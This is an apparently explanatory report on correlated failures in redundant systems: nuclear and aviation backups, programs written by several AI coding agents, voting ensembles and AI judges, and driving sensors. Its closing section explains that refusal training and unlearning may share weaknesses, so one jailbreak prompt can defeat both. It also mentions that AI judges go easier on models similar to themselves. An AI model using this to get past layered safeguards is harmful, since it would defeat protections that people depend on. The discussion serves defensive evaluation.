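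A hardwired backup cannot contain the same programming mistake as the main system, but it can still act at the wrong threshold if the designers of both systems misunderstood the reactor. The numerical limits are also judgements, but they stop an operator from avoiding a second system by making an optimistic claim about the first.

### Common-mode analysis in aviation

Airliner manufacturers commonly follow ARP4761A, a guideline that the engineering association SAE International published in 2023, to show that they meet 25.1309, the FAA's rule on catastrophic failures. The guideline describes three ways to look for common causes. Zonal analysis looks at equipment installed close together, such as a computer beneath a pipe that could leak. Particular risk analysis covers events such as bird strikes, fires and bursting engines. Common-mode analysis checks whether failures that engineers have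 treated as independent really are.

The common-mode analysis starts from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. The tree might show that an aircraft loses control of its elevators only if computers A and B both fail. Before multiplying the two failure probabilities, engineers must ask what A and B have in common, such as a requirement, a processor, a compiler, a factory or a maintenance procedure. For each shared item, they must show that it will not make both computers fail or that other precautions make the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must change the design. Airbus's dissimilar computers make some of these questions easier to answer.

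Software has no failure probability in this process. Manufacturers instead develop each program to an assurance level that depends on the worst harm it could cause, with the most thorough checking at Level A, for catastrophic consequences. The FAA treats a programming mistake as an error that may cause a failure, not as a failure, so the ban on catastrophic single failures does not automatically rule out using the same program in every channel. Boeing could therefore use a single program in all the 777's primary flight computers.

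Diversity can lower the required level. Under a companion guideline, ARP4754, a catastrophic failure condition normally calls for Level A. If the condition could occur only when two independent functions both go wrong, the manufacturer may be able to develop both to Level B, or one to Level A and the other to Level C. The functions must have different requirements and be developed separately. But the guideline includes no measurement showing that two programs with less checking are as safe as one with more.

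Nuclear regulators can demand a diverse backup more easily than aviation regulators can, because a reactor has a safe state and operators often have several minutes to reach it. A diverse backup on an aircraft has to be able to fly the plane and take over within seconds or less, which makes it more complex and gives it more ways to cause a failure of its own. Aviation regulators therefore have some reason to accept one very carefully developed program, although a mistake that the checks miss can still affect every channel.

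## Do programs written by different AI coding agents fail separately?

N-version programming has remained rare outside safety-critical systems because writing a program several times costs several times as much. AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run programs and correct its own mistakes. *Jas* (Hickey, 2026) describes producing five versions of a drawing application in about 120 hours of evening work. Hickey calls this a revival of N-version programming, although he compared the versions to find mistakes and did not have them vote.

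An early project, *Galapagos* (2024), used language models to write variants of a program to protect against compiler mistakes. Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026), in *PatchyBFT*, did the same for software that keeps computers in agreement despite Byzantine faults, and replaced up to 65% of its code. They check that each variant differs from the original in source code and after compilation, but leave open whether different models make different mistakes. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, warns that models may share weaknesses, as people with similar training do.

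### The missile problem again

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received the original specification and 15 worked examples. Forty-eight attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the rest, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer.

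The 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. The average program failed on 387 of them, compared with 698 for the students' programs, and 27 of the 48 programs never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429.

This excess is less than fourfold, which looks milder than the tenfold excess in 1986. But one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for most of the expected coincidences. Without it, independence predicts only about 31, while the observed number stays at 429. The excess is also much larger within each language:

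| Language | Programs admitted | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |

A recount by Shape of Code gives somewhat different figures for each language but shows the same overall pattern. The observed number hardly varies between languages because agents made the same mistake in all three.

Ron and colleagues also compared the programs in pairs. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, more than half of all pairs failed on exactly the same inputs:

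| Pairs of faulty programs | Number of pairs | Pairs with identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent system | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| Different agent systems | 158 | 87 (55%) |
| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |

Changing the agent or the language made failures only slightly more diverse. The choice of agent had more effect on the programs' quality. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

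### The wrong circle

Most of the failures came from two of the specification's 15 conditions. Both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the faulty program wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

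Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits two other conditions better than it fits the circle mistake. Those two conditions involve the angle formed by three points, and the specification leaves open whether to measure it only up to 180 degrees or all the way round. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the experiment's comparison function treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the two readings can give different answers close to a limit. In the circle mistake, the question was clear and the programs used the wrong geometry, so a clearer specification might not have prevented it.

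### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted the inputs on which at least two programs in a group were wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 11,844 trios never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

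Diversity does not explain most of the perfect trios. A trio cannot fail if two of its programs never fail, whatever the third does. The 27 flawless programs therefore guarantee 10,296 perfect trios, of which 2,925 have three flawless members and 7,371 have two. Of the other 7,000 trios, only 1,548 got through the million inputs without a failure. Overall, 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

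The agents' single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs and their trios on 131, a threefold reduction. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on about 0.3 inputs, a reduction of more than a thousandfold. The students' trios failed on fewer inputs than the agents' trios, 37 on average, even though the students' single programs were worse.

The published counts show why. They fit a pattern in which 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on another 10. At least two of the 18 appear in 5,406 trios, and the other pair appears in 46. The total, 5,452, matches the number of trios that failed.

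In Eckhardt and Lee's model, each of the 419 inputs has a difficulty of 18/48, or 0.375. With *q* = 0.375, the triplication formula 3*q*² − 2*q*³ gives 0.316, so a trio should fail on about 133 of the inputs, close to the observed average of 131. A vote among five programs would still fail on about 111.

Voting mainly protected against the one very poor program. That program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and without it the averages fall to 173 for single programs and 123 for trios. No trio failed on more than 419 inputs. This result resembles Littlewood and colleagues' argument that a second version is insurance against an unusually bad first one.

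### Redundancy effectiveness

The missile experiment covers only one problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompting strategy. The study used five languages and three strategies: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution.

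Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem. A program or voting group counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem. They then calculated redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected under independence that voting delivers:

effectiveness = (*R*(voting) − *R*(single)) ÷ (*R*(independent) − *R*(single))

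Here *R* is the share of problems solved correctly. Suppose single programs solve 80% of problems, a vote among three solves 84%, and a vote among three that failed independently would solve 90%. Voting gains 4 of the 10 percentage points possible with independent failures, so its effectiveness is 0.4.

The measured value was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 and 0.91. (These levels depend on the averaging. If all the programs that passed the basic tests are pooled, 68% were fully correct.)

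| Choice | Three versions, same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The choice of model mattered most. Each of the twelve models gained more from voting with other models' programs than with more of its own. Changing the language helped less, and asking for an unconventional solution hardly helped.

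Some combinations did much better than average. Programs from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reached an effectiveness of 0.69 in groups of five. But effectiveness measures only the gain from voting. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, had a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone had 0.98.

### One fault with many symptoms

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. On one problem, about how values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Eleven of the 34 came from a single small model.

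In another problem, many programs counted step by step instead of calculating the result directly, so they ran out of time on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models avoided it.

Nogueira and colleagues conclude that varied failure patterns can create an "illusion of diversity". Varied patterns still help a voter, even if the programs share a fault. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, four programmers made the same mistake with cosines, but it seldom made their programs fail together. However, programs with a common fault may fail together on inputs that the tests left out.

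### Better than which program?

The two studies' results are much closer than their conclusions suggest. Ron and colleagues call N-version programming with agents useful, while Nogueira and colleagues write that current models lack the independence it needs to be effective. For the missile programs, voting raised the share of flawless systems from 56% to 68%, and would have raised it to about 89% if the programs had failed independently. That is an effectiveness of about 0.37, although the number of tests affects the measure, so the comparison with 0.43 is rough.

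The disagreement is mostly about what voting should be compared with. In both studies, voting beat the average program but not the best one. The acceptance tests could not reliably pick out the best programs, because 200 random inputs have only an 8% chance of exposing a mistake that affects 419 inputs in a million. About 7,000 inputs would expose it with 95% probability, if the developer had correct answers to check against.

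Cheap versions can help before anyone puts them into service. Some programs got the circle right and others did not, so running them side by side would have revealed the disagreement without an answer key, and the developer could have corrected the mistake instead of relying on a vote. Comparison misses any mistake that every version shares, but Hickey used it to find gaps in his specification. When he moved a colour's saturation to zero and back, two versions turned it red and two restored the original colour. He estimates that a second version is enough to reveal most such gaps. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) likewise recommends sending one specification to several agents and then choosing or combining the results.

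### Pairing AI programs with human ones

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) extended earlier studies of contest programs, such as van der Meulen's, to code written by AI. They had 14 models solve three contest problems, then paired the resulting programs with each other and with older human ones. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed, which is an easier standard than a majority vote. AI programs again failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but a human program paired with an AI one usually did better than two AI programs or two human ones.

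The "3n+1" problem shows how pairing a human program with an AI program can help. On 3,725 of its 5,000 test inputs, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of those from commercial models. Exactly 3,725 test inputs put the larger number first, a case that many contestants forgot. Programs from smaller open models also tended to fail on these inputs, so AI authorship alone did not provide the diversity. In a problem about factorials, the AI programs failed on almost every input, perhaps because they got the output format wrong.

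Almeida and colleagues found that mixing programming languages greatly reduced failures, with one pairing of AI programs in C++ and Java failing 44,000 times less often than single programs. Such factors can be large even when the faulty programs all fail on the same inputs, because the calculation first removes the least reliable programs and most of those that remain are flawless. For example, if 10 programs in 1,000 contain an identical mistake and the rest are perfect, a random pair fails only about a hundredth as often as a single program.

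### Asking for an independent check

The agents in the missile experiment started from a specification, but developers may also ask a model to check an existing program. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* tests this with the faulty satellite-catalogue software. Three Claude models saw the code that counted disagreements between two catalogues, then wrote new programs to compute the same count. Of the 75 programs, 72 returned the same wrong answer, 932, when the correct figure was about 220.

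Asking for an "independent" program did not help, and neither did forbidding shared code. Some prompts included the catalogue's definitions of its status codes, which contradicted the faulty code, but 29 of the 30 programs written from those prompts still returned 932. One program contained a check that would have exposed the mistake. The experiment covers only one fault and one family of models, but it suggests that whoever writes the second program should not see the first.

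### Larger programs and newer models

These experiments used small tasks with fairly precise specifications, so they provide little evidence about wrong or missing requirements. The missile specification is four decades old and the contest problems date from 2021 or earlier, so solutions may have been in the models' training data. Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination, which makes it hard to distinguish an agent's typical behaviour from luck.

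Ron and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while Nogueira and colleagues mostly used smaller or older ones. Better models should write more flawless programs, but their remaining mistakes may still be similar. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. If that pattern continues, using programs from different models will become more valuable than using several from the best one.

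Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, tested larger programs. Under careful human supervision, Claude Opus 4.8 rebuilt ten standard Linux utilities from their manuals. On random inputs, the new versions were typically at least as reliable as the human-written ones. The study did not measure independence, but the two groups tended to fail in different ways, with fewer memory errors and more endless loops in the AI versions. A human and an AI version might therefore complement each other if the different kinds of failure also occur on different inputs.

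## How much do AI models gain from voting together?

AI models can vote by each answering the same question, without writing programs first. Developers use such ensembles to solve exam problems, check facts and grade the output of other models, which is known as AI judging. As with flight computers, they hope the majority will outvote any member that is wrong. This works less often when the members tend to be wrong on the same questions.

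### Effective votes

Suppose *N* models each answer correctly with probability *p*. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, each vote has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *N* independent votes has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. If every pair of models has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average rises to

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) ÷ *N*

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance:

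*N*(effective) = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of *r* = 0.4, 15 models are equivalent to 15 ÷ 6.6, or about 2.3, independent votes. If each model is wrong on 20% of questions, this correlation means that when one model is wrong, a given second model is also wrong 52% of the time.

| Models | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
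| 15 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

However many models vote, the effective number stays below 1/*r*.

The formula describes how much the average vote varies, which is not the same as how often the majority is wrong. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions, and compare two ways in which their mistakes could fall:

| Question | Models wrong, case 1 | Models wrong, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
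| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, as independence predicts, so the correlation is zero and there are three effective votes. But the majority is wrong on three questions in case 1 and on one in case 2. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail together.

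### Nine judges and fifteen lawyers

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to decide, for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. In a simulation of judges that made the same kinds of error independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best single model was more accurate than the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

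Unanimity was also a weaker sign of correctness than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. All nine models were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas with independent errors they would all be expected to be wrong on fewer than one. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those 51 pairs, so 9% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

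Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the nine models provided only 2.7 effective votes even where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and no internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote among all 15 scored 0.843. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge but voting cannot extract it.

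The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. Each question had four options, so 15 models guessing at random would produce at least one correct answer on 98.7% of the questions.

The evidence of shared mistakes is stronger. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Wrong votes do less harm when they are scattered. If six of fifteen models are right, the correct answer still gets the most votes when the other nine split evenly among three wrong options, but it loses when eight of the nine choose the same wrong option.

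Unequal ability also hurt the combined vote. The weakest model scored 0.577, and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The combined vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored well above their average of 0.746.

Some shared failures came from the test itself. Two of the ten hardest questions referred to a government resolution that the models had not received, and another contained an answer option that contradicted itself.

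### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared mistakes in two large public collections of multiple-choice answers. The first covered 71 models, and each question had three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In the second collection, which covered 349 models, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

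Two models can easily give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because test writers include tempting wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore compares each pair of models with the rest of the group, which answered the same questions. This measures whether two models are more alike than models in general, but it leaves out the mistakes that nearly all models share, which matter most when models vote.

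Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use models to screen job applicants. Each employer interviewed its top quarter, so an applicant needed only one employer to select them to get an interview, as in a 1-out-of-*n* system. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% would have got none. Some of the difference is legitimate, since all the employers were filling the same job and some applicants were unsuitable for it.

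### Questions that every model gets wrong

Voting can only choose among the answers the models give, so it fails on any question that all of them get wrong. Chen measured this limit on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between each pair of models predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model.

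The test format made a large difference. Each of the 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 questions in the same set, all the models missed the same ten. Given options, a few models will usually pick the right one by luck. Most people who use a language model give it no options, so multiple-choice tests probably make ensembles look more capable than they are.

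Adding members does not remove the effect of shared errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, imagine that each model has a hidden score for every case and votes wrongly when the score crosses a limit. If the scores of any two models have correlation ρ, a majority vote among infinitely many models still errs with probability

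*P*(wrong) = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, with ρ = 0.6, the error rate falls from 20% to about 14% and no further. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a limit of the same form.

This hidden correlation is usually higher than the correlation between right and wrong answers, so it does not belong in the effective-votes formula. In Chen's mathematics data, the hidden correlation was 0.78 and the correlation between right and wrong answers was 0.53.

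### Asking one model several times

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on each attempt. Self-consistency is the method of taking the most common of several answers from one model. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which this method raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. The paper argues that self-consistency corrects slips in reasoning, which vary between attempts, but not missing knowledge, which affects every attempt.

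Li and Hai found almost no gain from voting when models had to approve or reject something, such as a program or a factual claim. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. Repeated votes by the same model had a median hidden correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three votes barely reduced the losses from wrong decisions. For freely available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. A yes-or-no verdict probably leaves less room for random variation than a long calculation, which would explain why self-consistency did so much better on mathematics.

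*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that telling a model to approach the problem differently for each vote, using strategies such as "work backwards", did not help in a mathematics competition. The choice of model mattered much more. Kohli likewise found that rewording the instructions hardly changed the correlation between judges. Asking them to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46.

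Using different models can help if they are about equally good. Chen compared three attempts by the best model in a group with one attempt each by three models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated attempts and 0.42 between different models. The three different models scored 2.7 points higher on average. On an easier mathematics test, their advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

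When the models were unequal in ability, voting did worse on average than the best model alone. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, voting scored an average of 10 points below the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one.

### Where shared errors come from

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists what two models can have in common:

- **Data.** Companies train on much of the same public text and code, including its mistakes.
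- **Base model.** Developers often adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch.
- **Distillation.** One model may have learned from another's outputs.
- **Later training and tests.** Developers may use similar safety training and the same benchmarks. If they all correct the mistakes that a popular benchmark reveals, they may all leave the same other mistakes in place.
- **Tools.** Models may use the same instructions, search engine or software.

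Using models from different companies rules out few of these links. Kim and colleagues found that a shared architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and a shared developer raised it by 7. But among Kohli's nine judges, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information linked them.

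Better models also make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. They needed a measure that does not rise merely because accurate models agree on correct answers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

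Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full version of κ also uses the probability a model assigns to each answer. The average κ was higher in the more accurate groups. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, even after accounting for shared developers and architectures.

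The reason for this trend is uncertain. In Goel and colleagues' data, question difficulty explained little of it, and it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Tieman and Markou suspect that training data, methods and architectures are converging and that distillation may add to the effect, but they did not test this.

Better models can fail together less often even as their errors become more correlated. Two models with 20% error rates and a correlation of 0.4 are both wrong on 10.4% of questions. If their error rates fall to 5% while the correlation rises to 0.7, both are wrong on only 3.6%. But the second model then shares 72% of the first one's errors, up from 52%, so it is less useful as a check. Van der Meulen saw a similar pattern in contest programs written by people, whose failures became more correlated as the programs became more reliable.

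### Judges that favour similar models

An AI judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. If it would have made the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as correct.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade free-text answers from other models, and used a separate multiple-choice test to measure how similar each model was to each judge. The 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 marked 71% of the 7-billion version's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice test and the smaller Qwen 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Excluding a judge's own answers from a ranking therefore does not remove this bias.

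Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *q*₁ and *q*₂, with correlation *r* between their errors, then

*P*(both accept) = *q*₁*q*₂ + *r*√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

Across 15 models, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' judgements it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. (Both results came from simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, not from their written answers.)

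The formula shows why a model's accuracy can matter more than its family. If both models accept 20% of false claims, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate, with *r* still at 0.36, reduces joint acceptance to 4.2%.

Larger juries don't necessarily do better. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible jury of three from the five best small models in its comparison. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Letting judges debate made them worse. The best debate scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for its underlying model alone.

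### Cameras, radar and lidar

A self-driving car can carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. These sensors fail for different physical reasons. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar, and darkness affects neither radar nor lidar. This is the same kind of diversity as using both a pressure and a temperature limit to shut down a reactor.

But the car also needs software to recognise what the sensors detect, usually a neural network trained on labelled examples. Engineers may record all three sensors on the same drives and use one set of labels for all of them. If the drives included no overturned lorries, or the labellers treated them as background, the networks for all three sensors may learn to ignore such lorries even when the sensors detect them.

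Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the car brakes if any channel reports one. If their failures were independent, all three would miss one obstacle in a billion. If a tenth of each channel's misses come from a gap in the shared data, all three miss one in 10,000. This beta factor of one tenth is an assumption. Correlations measured on language models cannot replace it, because those models all received the same text, while the sensors here receive different signals.

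Giving each network separately collected data and separate labellers would reduce the shared gaps. Another option is a simple rule that makes the car slow down for any large solid object in its path, whether or not a network recognises it. This would also cause more unnecessary braking, which is itself dangerous.

Models that interpret both images and text can share errors with others in their family. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes voting within each family first, then among the families. If five of nine models are near-copies, they decide every ordinary majority vote. If the other four models each belong to a separate family, giving each family one vote reduces the near-copies to one vote in five. The method has no advantage when all families are the same size, and it can do worse than an ordinary vote if a family that is usually wrong gets a full vote.

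### Where voting does help

Voting compares better with a typical member than with the best one. In Kohli's experiment, the average judge was right on about 67.5% of the sentence pairs, 4.5 points less than the majority vote. Someone who can't tell which model is best for a task can therefore gain from a vote, just as a second program protects against an unusually bad first one. But a few hundred questions with known answers may be enough to find the best model. On Colombian law, 305 questions showed that Gemini was better than each of the others.

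*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to voting. It says that overlapping training data rules out full independence, but reports that errors in committees of different models were weakly enough correlated for voting to work in practice. It recommends voting mainly for classification. It also says that committees make AI judges more robust to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text being judged), because an attack that fools one model may not fool the majority.

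An ensemble can also examine its members' reasons instead of counting their answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system that does this in three steps:

1. It splits each model's solution into short steps and merges the steps that mean the same thing.
2. It finds the points where the solutions diverge.
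3. At each of these points, another model compares the next few steps on each side and chooses the better-supported one.

Suppose a problem requires converting minutes to hours, and only one of five models does so. The wrong answer wins the vote four to one. The auditing model identifies the step where the solutions differ and can check the conversion.

This method scored about 3 points higher than majority voting on average, across four ways of organising the models and four sets of problems. Having a model compare the complete solutions did no better than voting on average. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the auditor recovered the correct answer 65% of the time, while a majority vote by definition gets none of them right.

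The tests used small, older models, so the gain may differ for stronger ones. The auditor is also a language model, trained not to follow the majority. If it has the same misconception as the four models, it will choose their side. But checking one step is often easier than solving the whole problem, so the auditor may catch mistakes it would have made itself.

### Choosing the members and the threshold

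Developers can measure which models differ instead of relying on company names. Tieman and Markou collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how similar two models' responses were by compressing them together, since texts with similar phrasing and structure compress to a smaller size than unrelated ones. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, they selected groups of five models with very different responses.

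On ten unrelated benchmarks, majority votes by these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equally able models. Correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4, and the remaining questions had no majority. The gain is modest, about one wrong answer in ten removed, but selecting the groups required no answer key.

Changing the voting threshold helps more when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If approving a faulty program is much worse than rejecting a good one, requiring five of seven votes may be better than requiring four. Li and Hai estimated the best threshold from half of their test cases and tried it on the other half. On their scale, simple majority voting had a loss of 60.3. Choosing the threshold as if the models were independent reduced the loss to 52.5, and allowing for their correlations reduced it to 50.8. More than four-fifths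 of the improvement therefore came from accounting for how bad each kind of mistake is.

Another approach is to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Chen tested four programs designed to do this, and they achieved almost none of the possible gain. One of them, a language model given a description of each candidate's strengths, chose the same candidate every time.

### Different inputs and checks that are not learned

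Voting cannot supply a fact that all the models lack, so they need new information. In the Colombian test, a search of official documents might have found the missing resolution. The models should not all depend on one search engine or document collection, because an outdated page would then cause the same error in all of them.

A check that does not use a learned model can avoid many shared mistakes. Ghanem recommends program analysers and formal proofs, which do not inherit errors from training data. These checks are independent only for the kinds of fault they cover. In a separate part of the Colombian study, only about half of the laws and rulings that models cited were correct. A lookup in an official register would catch citations to laws that do not exist, but not citations to real laws that are irrelevant to the question.

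Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to detect shared errors without an answer key. They give each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, and two models that each accept both share that error. The check misses errors when a model rejects the true claim and accepts the false one, because those answers are consistent. It therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors, which can be close to zero for consistent models that are often wrong.

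Ghanem proposes testing whether a judge is independent of the model it checks by comparing how often it misses the model's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from an unrelated source. If the judge misses 30% of the model's mistakes and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, and a calculation that assumes independence makes the pair look three times as reliable as it is.

### Safety techniques that fail together

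Developers often apply several safety techniques to the same model, so that one can stop a harmful output that another lets through. Goel and colleagues point out that combining techniques improves safety more when their benefits are not correlated. They give the example of refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, and unlearning, which is supposed to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Researchers had proposed unlearning as an additional safeguard, but later work found that it functions much like refusal training.

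If unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge instead of removing it, a prompt that gets past one safeguard may also get past the other. Suppose each stops 99% of attempts to extract dangerous information. Independent safeguards would let through one attempt in 10,000, but two with exactly the same weakness would let through one in 100.

Even a low overlap in failures on random prompts would not be enough, because attackers do not choose prompts at random. They can keep trying until they find one that defeats both safeguards, then reuse it. Testers therefore need to attack the combination directly as well as measure each safeguard alone.
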